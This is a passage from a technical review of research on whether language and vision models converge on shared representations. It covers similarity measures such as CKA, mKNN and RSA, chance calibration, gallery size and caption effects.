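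Next-token prediction resembles a JEPA with bad views. The loss for a text c followed by token y is

−log p(y|c) = −f(c)·g(y) + log Σ exp(f(c)·g(y′))

The first term of the next-token prediction objective draws a text's vector towards that of its next token, and the second keeps the vectors from all becoming alike. The positive pair is the beginning of a document and its continuation, which share an author and a style as well as a subject. The objective also indirectly links texts that have the same next token. Common words such as "the" therefore link descriptions of unrelated scenes, while two descriptions of the same scene may have no direct link. Even with ideal data, the best solution is unique only up to an invertible linear map. Balestriero and LeCun proved that the two objectives resemble each other, but not that next-token prediction must align less well with vision. They treated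 that as a prediction to test.

### Tests of the theorem

They first trained the same small text encoder in several ways on the captions of 29,000 Flickr photographs, each of which has five captions. They then compared each version with a separately trained image model using mKNN with ten neighbours, where chance is 0.01. Training on pairs of captions for the same photograph gave a score of 0.062, training on altered copies of one caption gave 0.047, and next-token prediction gave 0.042. Giving the next-token model two captions of the same image in a row raised its score only to 0.043, so information about which captions belong together did not help unless the objective used it.

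Video made it possible to vary both the image pairs and the text pairs. The score was 0.067 when the image pairs came from different frames of a clip and the text pairs came from different captions of that clip. It was 0.059 when only the text pairs were formed this way, 0.043 when only the image pairs were, and 0.039 when neither were.

For larger tests, they trained text encoders with 109 million parameters on texts about 940 million web images. They compared these encoders with the vision model DINOv2 on the Wikipedia pictures and captions used by Huh and colleagues.

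| Text model | Training | mKNN with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good views | 21.6 million samples | 0.109 |
| Next-token prediction | 900 million samples | 0.111 |
| Bad views | 900 million samples | 0.088 |
| Good views | 900 million samples | 0.184 |
| Llama-3-70B | At least 15 trillion tokens | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | At least 15 trillion tokens | 0.154 |
| CLIP's text encoder | 400 million image–text pairs | 0.124 |

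The claim that good views need 42 times fewer samples comes from the first two rows. The reduction in tokens is 14-fold, because each good-view sample contains three texts. Balestriero and LeCun did not score the next-token model earlier in training, so it may have reached 0.109 sooner.

With the full 900 million samples, the good-view model scored higher than language models more than 600 times its size. It also had a higher CKA score, 0.507 against 0.418 for Qwen2.5-72B. The score of 0.184 is an average of three training runs. A fourth run, with a different setting, scored 0.121, and the average of all four was 0.168.

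These results are strong evidence that the choice of training pairs affects agreement, because the three 109-million-parameter models used the same texts. They are weaker evidence that text alone leads to the geometry of images, because the pairing requires knowing which texts describe the same picture. Also, two of the three texts for each picture were generated by a captioning program that processes images with CLIP. When Balestriero and LeCun replaced these captions with text-only paraphrases of the original web description in a smaller experiment, the score fell from 0.107 to 0.060.

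None of the experiments meets all the theorem's assumptions. DINOv2 learned from crops of single photographs, which are bad views. A score of 0.184 is far below the 1 that the theorem predicts.

Balestriero and LeCun tested more directly whether a rotation is the right kind of map. They fitted rotations and unrestricted linear maps from image vectors to text vectors on 30,000 Flickr pairs, then used a text decoder to turn the results into captions. On new Flickr pictures, the unrestricted map scored slightly higher than the rotation on CIDEr, a measure of similarity to human captions (0.531 against 0.504). On COCO pictures, however, the rotation scored 0.802 and the unrestricted map 0.635. With its extra freedom, the unrestricted map had mostly fitted peculiarities of Flickr, much as unrestricted maps between languages had fitted noise in the word pairs.

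### Agreement based on shared attributes

Bangachev and colleagues proposed a different explanation in May 2026. It builds on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents an item roughly as a sum of vectors for its attributes. A picture of a dog on a beach might combine the vectors for "dog", "sand" and "sea". They write the embedding of item X as

f(X) = A(Z(X) ∘ M(X)) + η

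Z(X) is a list of zeros and ones that marks which attributes the item has, and it is the only term that is the same in every model. M(X) lists each attribute's strength, and ∘ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The columns of A are the attribute vectors, and η is error.

If the attribute vectors are nearly at right angles and the error is small, the dot product of two items is approximately the sum of the products of their strengths on the attributes they share. Items that share many attributes are then close together in every model, but their exact distances vary with the strengths. This would explain why models can agree on neighbours and still have different overall geometries.

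However, the guarantee for neighbours is loose. If strengths can differ by a factor of two, one shared attribute can contribute up to four times as much as another, so an item with three shared attributes can rank above one with ten. The account also assumes that all models have the same attributes and represent them linearly, so it doesn't explain why training would produce this structure.

Bangachev and colleagues tested the idea on 30 sets of embeddings from text, image and combined models. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. On COCO pictures and captions, the sparse features usually had higher mKNN scores than the original vectors, especially when text was compared with images. This fits the idea, but the procedure also dropped features active for more than 10% of items, so some of the gain could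 come from removing common components that carry little information. A much simpler correction, centring the vectors, raised agreement for every pair of models.

They also predicted that models would agree more on common words, because more training examples mean less error in a word's vector. Agreement between language models and text embedding models did fall as words became rarer. The drop was roughly proportional to one over the square root of word frequency, which is how statistical error normally depends on the number of samples. The pattern remained when they used only words of one part of speech, or only words that every model treats as a single token, so differences in how the models split words are an unlikely cause.

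## Correcting similarity scores for model size

In 2024, Huh and colleagues found that language models that predict text better have representations more similar to those of vision models. Better models are usually larger, with longer vectors and more layers, and both can raise a similarity score even when two models have nothing in common. Gröger and colleagues measured the two effects and repeated the experiment with a correction for them. The upward trend largely disappeared for CKA and other scores that compare whole spaces, but it remained for scores based on shared neighbours. Two later papers dispute what this result means.

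### Why wide models look alike

Suppose X and Y are two unrelated tables, each with n items and d random numbers per item. The numbers are independent, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. One might expect their CKA to be near zero. The formula was

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Each entry of YᵀX is a sum of n random products. The sum is zero on average, but it typically misses zero by about √n, so its square averages n. With d² entries, the numerator comes to about nd². In XᵀX, the d entries on the diagonal are each about n, and the squares of the remaining entries average n. All the squares together add up to about dn² + d²n, or nd(n + d), and the same holds for YᵀY. Therefore

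CKA ≈ nd² / (nd(n + d)) = d / (n + d)

Gröger and colleagues give the nearly identical formula d/(n + d − 1). With 1,024 items, two unrelated spaces score about 0.5 if they have 1,024 dimensions and 0.8 if they have 4,096.

CKA can give two unrelated spaces a high similarity score because random vectors with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other. An item's dot product with itself is then much larger than its dot products with other items. Both spaces have this pattern, whatever the items are, and CKA counts it as agreement.

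Real embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, which lowers the chance score. Shi and colleagues give an exact formula for the average CKA over all random pairings of the items:

chance CKA = √(p p′) / (n − 1)

Here p and p′ are the effective dimensions of the two spaces. A space's effective dimension is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along its main directions. A model with 4,096 dimensions might have an effective dimension of only 100. Two such models would have a chance CKA of about 0.1 on 1,024 items, compared with 0.8 in the idealized case.

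Width also inflates CKA when two spaces do share some structure. Gröger and colleagues consider vectors that mix a shared part with a part private to each space, in proportions that make the true CKA equal to ρ². For n items and d dimensions, the same count of entries as before gives a measured CKA of about (ρ²n + d)/(n + d). If the true value is 0.25, the measured value on 1,024 items is 0.63 with 1,024 dimensions and 0.85 with 4,096, and it approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows.

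The mKNN score avoids this problem because its chance score is exactly k/(n − 1), which does not depend on width. For ten neighbours and 1,024 items, the chance score is just under 0.01.

Measures that use all pairs of items don't necessarily have the problem either. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, RSA scores for unrelated spaces stayed near zero at every width. RSA leaves out each item's comparison with itself, and the correlation subtracts the average distance.

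### Why deep models look alike

The other effect comes from keeping only the best-matching pair of layers, as Huh and colleagues did. A language model with 32 layers and a vision model with 24 give 768 scores to choose from. If all of them are due to chance, Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum is at most

μ + Cσ√(log M)

where M is the number of layer pairs, μ and σ describe the average and spread of the chance scores, and C is a constant.

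Choosing the best-scoring layer pair inflates the score more when chance scores vary more. For mKNN with ten neighbours and 1,024 items, chance scores have a standard deviation of about 0.001 if the items' overlaps are independent. Choosing the best of 768 unrelated layer pairs would then raise the score from about 0.010 to 0.013, still far below the 0.16 that Huh and colleagues reported.

Taking the maximum over layers can have a much larger effect on CKA, because layers differ in effective dimension and so in their chance scores, and the maximum tends to select the layers where chance scores are highest. Deeper models are usually wider too, so the effects of depth and width tend to occur together.

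### Calibration by shuffling

The correction estimates the chance score from the models' own vectors. Gröger and colleagues first compute the score for every layer pair and keep the highest, as usual. They then shuffle the captions so that each picture is paired with a random caption, using the same shuffle for all layers, and recompute the scores, again keeping the highest. Shuffling leaves the geometry within each model unchanged and destroys only the correspondence between pictures and captions.

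They repeat this a few hundred times, sort the real score together with the shuffled ones, and take the value 95% of the way up the list as a threshold, τ. With 500 shuffles there are 501 scores, and τ is the 476th smallest. The calibrated score is

s′ = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

where s is the original score. A score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and perfect agreement remains 1. If the models are unrelated, the calibrated score will be above zero at most 5% of the time.

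The table applies the formula to the example with a true CKA of 0.25 and to an mKNN score of 0.16. For simplicity, it uses the average chance score as the threshold for CKA, although the real threshold would be slightly higher.

| Measure | Original score | Threshold | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA, 1,024 dimensions | 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| CKA, 4,096 dimensions | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
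| mKNN, any width | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.15 |

In this idealized case, calibration recovers the true CKA at both widths. The apparent rise from 0.625 to 0.85 came entirely from the longer vectors. The mKNN score hardly changes, because calibration had little to subtract from it.

Researchers had proposed corrections to CKA before. In 2022, Tianyu Cui and colleagues used regression to remove similarity that comes from the inputs, since two networks can look alike merely because some inputs resemble each other. In 2024, Alex Murphy, Joel Zylberberg and Alona Fyshe applied a version of CKA that removes the bias caused by having few items and many dimensions. In simulations, calibration by shuffling gave almost the same results as this debiased CKA, but calibration also works for any measure with a known maximum and corrects for choosing the best layers.

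### The 2024 experiment repeated

Gröger and colleagues used the same 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions as Huh and colleagues. They compared 12 language models with 17 vision models, for a total of 204 pairs. The ratio of dimensions to items ranged from 0.19 to 8, so the CKA expected by chance could differ greatly between pairs. For each measure, they calculated how strongly agreement correlated with how well the language models ranked at predicting text.

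| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance, turned into a similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKA restricted to shared neighbours | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The Procrustes figures come from only 48 pairs, all with DINOv2 vision models, because the calculation is slow. On those pairs, CKA's correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.31. With videos in place of pictures, CKA again lost its trend and mKNN again kept it, provided the video model was large enough.

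These correlations measure only whether agreement grows with ability. All 204 pairs scored above chance on both CKA and mKNN, most with the smallest p-value that 500 shuffles can give. Language and vision models therefore share some overall structure, but after calibration there is little sign that better language models share more of it. A weaker trend does remain in CKA, with a correlation of 0.45.

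The fall from 0.65 to −0.01 for debiased CKA is puzzling because its average chance score is already zero at any width. The fall would have to come from choosing among layers or from unusually large chance scores. The table of correlations also leaves out RSA, which would have been a useful check because it covers all pairs of items and has almost no width bias.

### Neighbours without distances

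Gröger and colleagues also tested whether models agree on how close neighbours are. They used a version of CKA that replaces the dot product of two items with

exp(−distance² / 2σ²)

A small σ makes this value nearly zero for all but the closest items, so the score depends on exact distances within small neighbourhoods. With σ = 0.1, the original scores were close to 1, but calibration reduced them to about zero, and most pairs of models scored no better than chance. With larger σ, the models did agree, but their agreement no longer increased with the models' ability.

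This test is weaker evidence than it looks. The vectors all have length 1, and with σ = 0.1, two items at a distance of 0.5 have a similarity of about 0.000004. Unless many items are much closer than that, almost every entry in both tables is close to zero, except each item's similarity to itself. The test also uses the same σ for both models, so two spaces that differ only in how tightly their items are packed would score poorly.

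Based on these results, Gröger and colleagues propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained with different data and objectives converge on shared local neighbourhoods. The name refers to Plato's student Aristotle, who looked for general forms in particular things rather than in a separate realm. They describe the hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one. It is a weaker claim, because spaces with the same full geometry must have the same neighbours, but not the reverse.

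Gröger and colleagues caution that calibration can show only whether agreement exceeds chance, because there is no outside standard for how high a similarity score should be. They note that the shuffling test assumes the items are interchangeable, so data with groups of related items need a shuffle that takes the groups into account. Calibration also can't correct for an unrepresentative set of pictures or a biased choice of models. They add that whole geometries might still converge in larger or different experiments. Koepke and colleagues have since questioned how fine-grained the agreement on neighbours that remains after calibration is.

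### Separating scale from distance

In September 2026, You and colleagues objected that this comparison changes two things at once. mKNN is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. If mKNN keeps its trend and CKA loses it, either difference could be the reason.

They therefore needed a global measure that ignores distances, and used the share of links common to both models' minimum spanning trees (the shortest networks connecting all items). Building such a tree means going through all pairs of items from closest to furthest and linking a pair only if no chain of links already connects them.

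Unlike neighbour lists, the tree always links separate groups of points. If points lie at 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10 on a line, each point's two nearest neighbours are in its own group of three, so the neighbour lists don't show how the two groups relate. The tree has to connect all the points, so it includes the link from 2 to 8.

You and colleagues then added distances gradually. They divided all distances in each space by that space's 90th percentile, which removes differences in overall scale. A link or neighbour that appears in both spaces, at distances d and d′, counts as

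w = exp(−|log d − log d′| / τ)

In this formula, τ is a tolerance, unrelated to the calibration threshold. If the two distances differ by 10%, the shared link counts as 0.91 with τ = 1, 0.39 with τ = 0.1, and less than 0.0001 with τ = 0.01. With an unlimited tolerance, every shared link counts fully, as in the original measures.

This test used the same 204 pairs of models, with calibration. When distances were ignored, all pairs scored above chance on both measures. Pairs with a high mKNN nearly always had a high tree overlap too, with a rank correlation of 0.968. When distances counted, both scores fell similarly. With τ = 0.1, mKNN fell to 39% of its original value and tree overlap to 35%. With τ = 0.01, they fell to 5.8% and 5.5%.

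A stricter standard necessarily lowers scores, so the trend with model size is more informative. The next table gives the average rank correlation between model size and agreement within model families. It covers local and global comparisons, each with and without distances, at several tolerances.

| Models varied in size | Measure | Distances ignored | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
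| Language | mKNN (local) | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Language | Tree (global) | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Vision | mKNN (local) | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Vision | Tree (global) | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.59 | −0.17 |

You et al. conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them. They got similar results when they scaled distances in other ways, used cosine similarity, adjusted distances to the local shape of the data, or tested 143 pairs of video and text models.

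The strictest column deserves little weight. Two models with an mKNN of 0.12 share about 1,200 of their 10,240 neighbour entries. At τ = 0.0001, the average score falls to 0.08% of its original value, so those 1,200 entries together contribute about as much as one perfect match. At that level, chance would weaken almost any trend.

The moderate tolerances are a better test, and their results depend on which models vary. With τ = 0.1, the trend for language models falls by half or more, while the trend for vision models hardly changes. Larger vision models therefore seem to agree more closely with language models on distances, at least to within about 10%.

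### Which kinds of agreement imply others

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues argued that these papers reach different conclusions partly because they apply standards of different strength. They arranged the standards by which ones imply others:

all distances, up to scale → order of all distances → each item's ranking of the others → neighbour lists

order of all distances → minimum spanning tree

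If two models agree perfectly on what is to the left of an arrow, they also agree perfectly on what is to its right. Huh and colleagues' derivation predicts agreement on all distances, at the far left, but their main evidence is mKNN, at the far right. A perfect CKA score also requires all distances to agree up to scale.

Neighbour lists and spanning trees lie on separate branches because neither determines the other. For example, if a rectangle is one unit high and two units wide, moving one bottom corner sideways can make the bottom edge either 1.9 or 2.1 units long. In both versions, the other three corners are in the same order of distance from each corner. But the tree changes, because it consists of both short sides and whichever long side is shorter.

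The order holds strictly only when agreement is perfect. Two models can have almost identical distances between items but different neighbour lists if an item's tenth and eleventh neighbours are almost equally far away. Unrelated spaces with very many dimensions can have a CKA close to 1 while their mKNN stays at chance level.

Shi and colleagues also question how global the tree measure is. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so these links make up at least half of every tree. In the 136 language–vision pairs they tested, about 88% of the links that the two trees shared were links to nearest neighbours. This helps explain why You and colleagues found such a close correlation between tree overlap and mKNN.

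The remaining links connect groups of neighbours, so they are the ones that test global structure. At the middle layers, 93% of model pairs shared more of these links than expected by chance, and at the last layer all pairs did. This is good evidence that models share global structure, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the overlap grows with model size, so the evidence for convergence is weak.

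They object that Gröger and colleagues calibrate after choosing the best layers. Suppose one pair of layers has a CKA of 0.6 and a chance score of 0.1, and another has a CKA of 0.5 and a chance score of 0.45. The highest real score is 0.6, from the first pair, but the highest shuffled score is about 0.45, from the second. Calibrating the maximum gives (0.6 − 0.45)/0.55, or 0.27. Calibrating the best pair against its own chance score gives (0.6 − 0.1)/0.9, or 0.56. If larger models have a layer with a very high chance score, their calibrated CKA can fall even though their best match has improved.

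The test covered four families of language models. The figures are average rank correlations between model size and the highest CKA with vision models.

| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend disappeared, weakened or reversed in the three families where the largest chance score grew at least as fast as CKA. It persisted in Pythia, where CKA grew faster. Shi and colleagues could predict the thresholds for the last three families from each model's vectors alone, before comparing any of them with a vision model. When they fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or end of each network, the calibrated trend kept its original direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

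But this explanation is incomplete. Shi and colleagues had predicted that calibrating each pair of layers separately, before taking the maximum, would preserve the direction of the LLaMA-1 trend, but the trend reversed to −0.88. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA also had only three model sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant.

The two papers also disagree about debiased CKA. Gröger and colleagues pooled all the models and found that calibration removed its trend. Shi and colleagues looked within model families and found that calibration changed it by no more than 0.06 in any family. The different methods mean the figures are not directly comparable, but the disagreement still needs explaining.

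Gröger and colleagues suggested that the models' distances don't match because different training methods stretch them by different amounts while preserving their order. If so, a curve that always rises should convert one model's distances into the other's. Shi and colleagues tested this and found that fitting such a curve instead of a straight line explained at most about 0.1% more of the mismatch. Language and vision models therefore differ in which pairs of items are further apart, as well as in how far apart they are.

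The trends can also depend on how researchers prepare the vectors. Huh and colleagues limited extreme values before scaling each vector to length 1, and the later papers did the same. With this step, Shi and colleagues found that agreement with vision models at the middle layers rose with size in the BLOOMZ family, with correlations of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN after they subtracted the average chance score. When they scaled the vectors without limiting extreme values, the correlations became −1.00 and −0.92, so larger models agreed less with vision models, even on neighbours.

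## Repeating the image and caption test with millions of examples

The 2024 experiment and most of the later corrections to it looked for neighbours among only 1,024 pictures and captions. Koepke and colleagues repeated the test with up to 15 million. A vision model and a language model that had shared more than 10% of their neighbours now shared less than 1%, while pairs of models of the same kind kept at least half of their agreement.

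### Why a small gallery raises the score

A nearest-neighbour search always returns something, even when the gallery contains no good match. One Wikipedia caption describes the rear of a 2004 Volvo S80. Among 1,024 items, the language model's nearest caption is for a 1995 Holden station wagon. With so few cars in the gallery, any two models that recognize cars are likely to pick some of the same ones. In a gallery of a million, the language model finds a caption for the same Volvo seen from the front, whereas a vision model may find a different car photographed from the same angle. Both are better matches than the Holden, but they are different items.

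Nearest neighbours are farther apart in the small gallery than in the large one, which confirms that the small gallery is sparse. In the vision model DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between an item and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 with 1,024 items to 0.91 with a million. In the language model OpenLLaMA-3B, it rose from 0.50 to 0.76.

An idealized example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that two models sort items into the same 100 topics of equal size but arrange the items within each topic at random. In a gallery of 1,100 items, every item has exactly ten others in its topic. Those ten are its nearest neighbours in both models, so mKNN with k = 10 is 1. In a gallery of 1.1 million, each topic has 11,000 items, and each model's ten nearest neighbours are an independent random draw from the topic. The score drops to about 0.0009, even though the models have not changed.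 If k also grows to about 1% of the gallery, enough to cover the whole topic, the score returns to 1.

### From a thousand items to 15 million

Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 items as queries and enlarged the gallery, first with a million items from Wikipedia and then with 15 million from LAION, a collection of web images and their captions. They removed duplicate pictures and captions because a copy of the query would be its nearest neighbour in both spaces. The table shows the scores for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B and the score expected by chance.

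| Gallery | Neighbours (k) | mKNN | Chance | Ratio to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.135 | 0.0098 | 14 |
| 15 million | 10 | 0.008 | 0.0000007 | 12,000 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.058 | 0.00098 | 59 |
| 15 million | 1 | 0.001 | 0.00000007 | 15,000 |

When k stayed at 1% of the gallery's size, the score hardly changed as the gallery grew. Herbst and colleagues found the same stability on a smaller scale, using 1, 5 and 10 neighbours among 102, 512 and 1,024 pictures respectively, with detailed captions.

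Koepke and colleagues tested whether the score at fixed k falls only because matching neighbours is harder in a larger gallery, whatever the models. They compared language models with each other and vision models with each other. For the single nearest neighbour, two sizes of OpenLLaMA scored between 0.59 and 0.62 at every gallery size up to a million, and two sizes of DINOv2 scored between 0.35 and 0.45. Agreement is easier for these pairs because the models in each share a training recipe. DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, which were trained differently, agreed less, but no pair of the same kind lost more than half of its score as the gallery grew. The score between text and images fell about 50-fold over the same range.

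The fall also occurred with larger versions of both models, with two other vision models, with two other families of language models, and when Koepke and colleagues chose the best layers again for each gallery size. They also had Google's Gemini write new captions, averaging 478 words, for the million Wikipedia pictures. These captions raised the scores but did not prevent the fall. Scores fell in the same way when they compared text with video or sound, in galleries of up to 100,000 items.

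### Whether 0.008 is a low score

The score in the large gallery is still 12,000 times higher than chance, so one could argue that the agreement has not collapsed. Relative to chance, the agreement is much stronger in the large gallery than in the small one.

Koepke and colleagues compare the score with the scores of pairs of models of the same kind, rather than with chance. This is a better standard for a claim that models are converging on one representation, because beating chance only shows that two spaces have something in common. In the example with 100 topics, the models score 100 times higher than chance without agreeing on anything within a topic. Koepke and colleagues also found that most of the matches remaining in the largest galleries were near-duplicates their filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

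But near-duplicates probably can't explain the whole score of 0.008 for ten neighbours. Only about one item in a thousand had the same nearest neighbour in both spaces. If each of those matches were a single near-duplicate, together they would add only 0.0001 to the score.

The ratio to chance also shows that the shared structure is finer than 100 broad topics. Two models that agreed only on those topics could score at most 100 times chance. To reach 0.008 by agreeing only on which group each item belongs to, they would need to agree on 12,000 groups of about 1,250 items each. Real agreement doesn't fall into equal groups like these, but some of it clearly extends to groups much smaller than 1% of the gallery. It weakens quickly at finer levels, and it is only partial even at the 1% level, where the models share about 14% of their neighbours.

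### What remains after calibration

Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on local neighbourhoods, because mKNN still trended upward after calibration. Koepke and colleagues reply that these neighbourhoods are not very local. Ten neighbours among 1,024 items are about 1% of the gallery, and agreement stays stable as the gallery grows if the neighbourhood remains about 1% of it. In the gallery of a million, better language models no longer showed higher agreement with ten neighbours, but they did with 10,000, which is again 1%.

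This argument is right about neighbourhood size. Calibration removes the agreement expected by chance, but it can't show whether two models agree on lighthouses in general or on which lighthouses are most alike. The same limit applies to the spanning trees of You and colleagues, which link the same 1,024 items. This limit does not overturn the finding that better language models agree more with vision models at the 1% level.

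The lack of a trend at the finer level is weaker evidence. At a score of 0.01, the 1,024 queries produce only about 100 matches in total. A count that small varies by about 10% by chance, so modest differences between language models would be hard to see.

### Newer language models

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the 2024 trend had continued. They tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 items. They fitted a straight line to 19 older models from the 2024 study, predicting agreement with DINOv2 from a model's test score, and applied the line to 36 newer models. They measured its success by

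R² = 1 − Σ(a − â)² / Σ(a − ā)²

where a is a model's actual agreement, â is the agreement predicted by the line and ā is the newer models' average. A perfect prediction gives 1. A negative value means that the line predicts worse than simply using the average for every model.

| Test of ability | 19 older models | 36 newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Wikitext (predicting text) | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.75 | 0.30 |
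| ARC (science questions) | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The trend partly continued on Wikitext and HellaSwag, which are close to what language models learn in training. On the other four tests, newer models scored higher than the best older ones without agreeing more with DINOv2. Newer models that had no further training to follow instructions or to reason also departed from the trend, so that training was not the cause. When Koepke and colleagues analysed models with and without such training separately, R² was negative even for Wikitext and HellaSwag, so the partial trend on those two tests is not robust.

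Curves fitted to all 55 models without assuming a straight line flattened for the most capable ones, at least when agreement was measured with calibrated RSA or CKA. On those measures, R² for the newer models was also negative on all six tests, although a negative R² alone could mean that agreement is still rising, but more slowly than before. The plateau appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2, though nobody has yet tested what happens when vision and language models improve together.

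The Wikipedia captions are probably part of the reason. Herbst and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 between MMLU scores and agreement on the DOCCI captions, and it was still 0.59 when they shortened those captions to a tenth of their length. With CC3M, a set of short machine-written captions, it was only 0.26. Clean, informative captions therefore seem to matter more than long ones. These tests also used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so they show only that the trend continues at a coarse level.

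### Several captions for one picture

The 2024 test paired pictures and captions one to one, but many captions can describe a picture and many pictures can fit a caption. Koepke and colleagues tested the effect of multiple matches with a dataset that has up to 12 generated images for each text prompt and 11 generated captions for each real picture. The mKNN score with ten neighbours fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as they added images, and from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added captions. Scores also fell for real Wikipedia pictures with up to five captions each, and for captions with up to five pictures each.

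This drop comes from the scoring method. An image may be one of 12 generated from the same prompt, and the other 11 can fill all ten places in its neighbour list. The language model has only one vector for that prompt, so its ten neighbours must come from other prompts. Even two models in perfect agreement would then score close to zero. CKA and RSA, which are based on all pairs, barely changed when Koepke and colleagues added images or captions. As images were added, CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66, and RSA between 0.56 and 0.59.

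The paper's first version, from April 2026, counted this drop as a further reduction in alignment. A later version describes it as a limitation of the test. The effect of a larger gallery, however, is evidence about the models, because text–image pairs lose far more of their agreement than same-kind pairs do.

Extra captions can even raise agreement if their vectors are averaged instead of treated as separate items. He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Many-to-Many, Yet Convergent*, averaged a language model's vectors for up to five human captions of the same picture. The more captions they averaged, the better a linear map could predict the vision model's vectors from the language model's, and vice versa. Averaging the vectors of several images generated for one caption had a similar effect. This fits Kutlu's account of how the wording of a single caption lowers the score.

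He and colleagues also used pairs of generated images from which people had chosen the one that better matched the prompt. The preferred images aligned more closely with the text in all eight pairs of models. Vision and language models therefore share some distinctions finer than a picture's general subject, although the preferred images may simply show the subject more clearly.

### Broad categories and fine differences

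To separate coarse from fine agreement, Koepke and colleagues used the ImageNet validation set, which has 50 photographs in each of 1,000 classes. They used Gemini to generate captions ranging from one short sentence to more than 1,000 words. The neighbours found with the vision and language models were usually from the right class but rarely the same photograph.

The gap between text and images depended strongly on the measure. Text–image agreement reached 83% to 92% of the level between vision models on CKA, but only 51% to 58% on RSA. The reason is how CKA weights the directions in which the data vary. It can be written as

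CKA = Σ wᵢ w′ⱼ (uᵢ·u′ⱼ)²

where uᵢ lists the items' positions along the ith main direction of one space, scaled to length 1, and wᵢ is proportional to the variance in that direction. The symbols with a dash refer to the other space. If one direction has ten times the variance of another in both spaces, its match counts 100 times as much. RSA with rank correlation depends on the order of all the distances, which small directions can change.

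Koepke and colleagues then reduced DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B to their few largest directions and added the others back. RSA between the two models peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 with all directions included. Those three directions held 27% and 31% of the two models' variance but accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA, which changed by 0.01. In tests with 12 language models, RSA peaked at three directions in 23 of 24 cases.

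Adding the smaller directions back reduced RSA by only 0.02 between two vision models and 0.003 between two language models. If these directions were noise, they would have lowered those correlations more. Models of the same kind therefore share this finer structure, while text and image models organize it differently. Balestriero and LeCun, whose theorem attributes weak text–image agreement to the training pairs, saw a similar pattern in their own models. After the best rotation, the correlation between image and text vectors was 0.70 along the text model's largest direction and had fallen to about 0.1 by the 60th.

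Three directions are enough to describe the agreement on how all the distances rank, but not the agreement on neighbours. Herbst and colleagues needed about 100 directions to preserve the mKNN score, which collapsed when they kept very few.

The division into shared coarse structure and separate fine structure is also less clear than Koepke and colleagues suggest. When they calculated RSA within each class, text–image agreement was 77% to 85% of the agreement between vision models. When they compared only the class averages, text–image agreement was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 between the two least similar vision models. Text–image agreement therefore falls short of agreement between vision models by about the same proportion between classes as within them.

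Longer captions narrowed the gap but stopped helping at 100 to 250 words. On the Wikipedia pictures, lengthening Gemini's captions raised text–image RSA from 0.48 to 0.64, with most of the gain by about 250 words. Koepke and colleagues conclude that missing detail in the captions is not the main cause of the gap. An alternative explanation for the plateau is that averaging a language model's hidden states over hundreds of words blurs the details that a longer caption adds. Comparisons between language models wouldn't reveal this, because averaging would blur the same text in both models.

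Separate evidence suggests that captions can support more agreement than separately trained models reach. In tests by Herbst and colleagues on the DOCCI pictures, those models scored a little above 0.3. Qwen3-VL-Embedding, which was trained on text and images together, scored 0.445 on the same captions.

### Agreement among text models

The strongest agreement in the ImageNet study was between language models. Koepke and colleagues compared six, from different families, on captions of photographs within one class. With 50 pictures of the same kind of dog, for example, this tests whether the models agree on which captions are more alike. Averaged over the classes, the RSA between models ranged from 0.94 to 0.98. Language models therefore agree with each other here even on fine distinctions, although the scores between text and images were low.

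On the Wikipedia pictures, RSA between language models ranged from 0.92 to 0.99 for Gemini captions of every length. With the original captions, one pair of models from different families scored only 0.75, so short, noisy text lowers agreement even between language models.

These scores show that the models order the captions in nearly the same way, not that their distances are equal or that they have the same nearest neighbours. The models also read the same captions, all written by one program following fixed instructions. Two long captions that share many words may be close together in any language model, so some of the agreement could come from wording. A comparison based only on word counts would show how much of the agreement wording explains.

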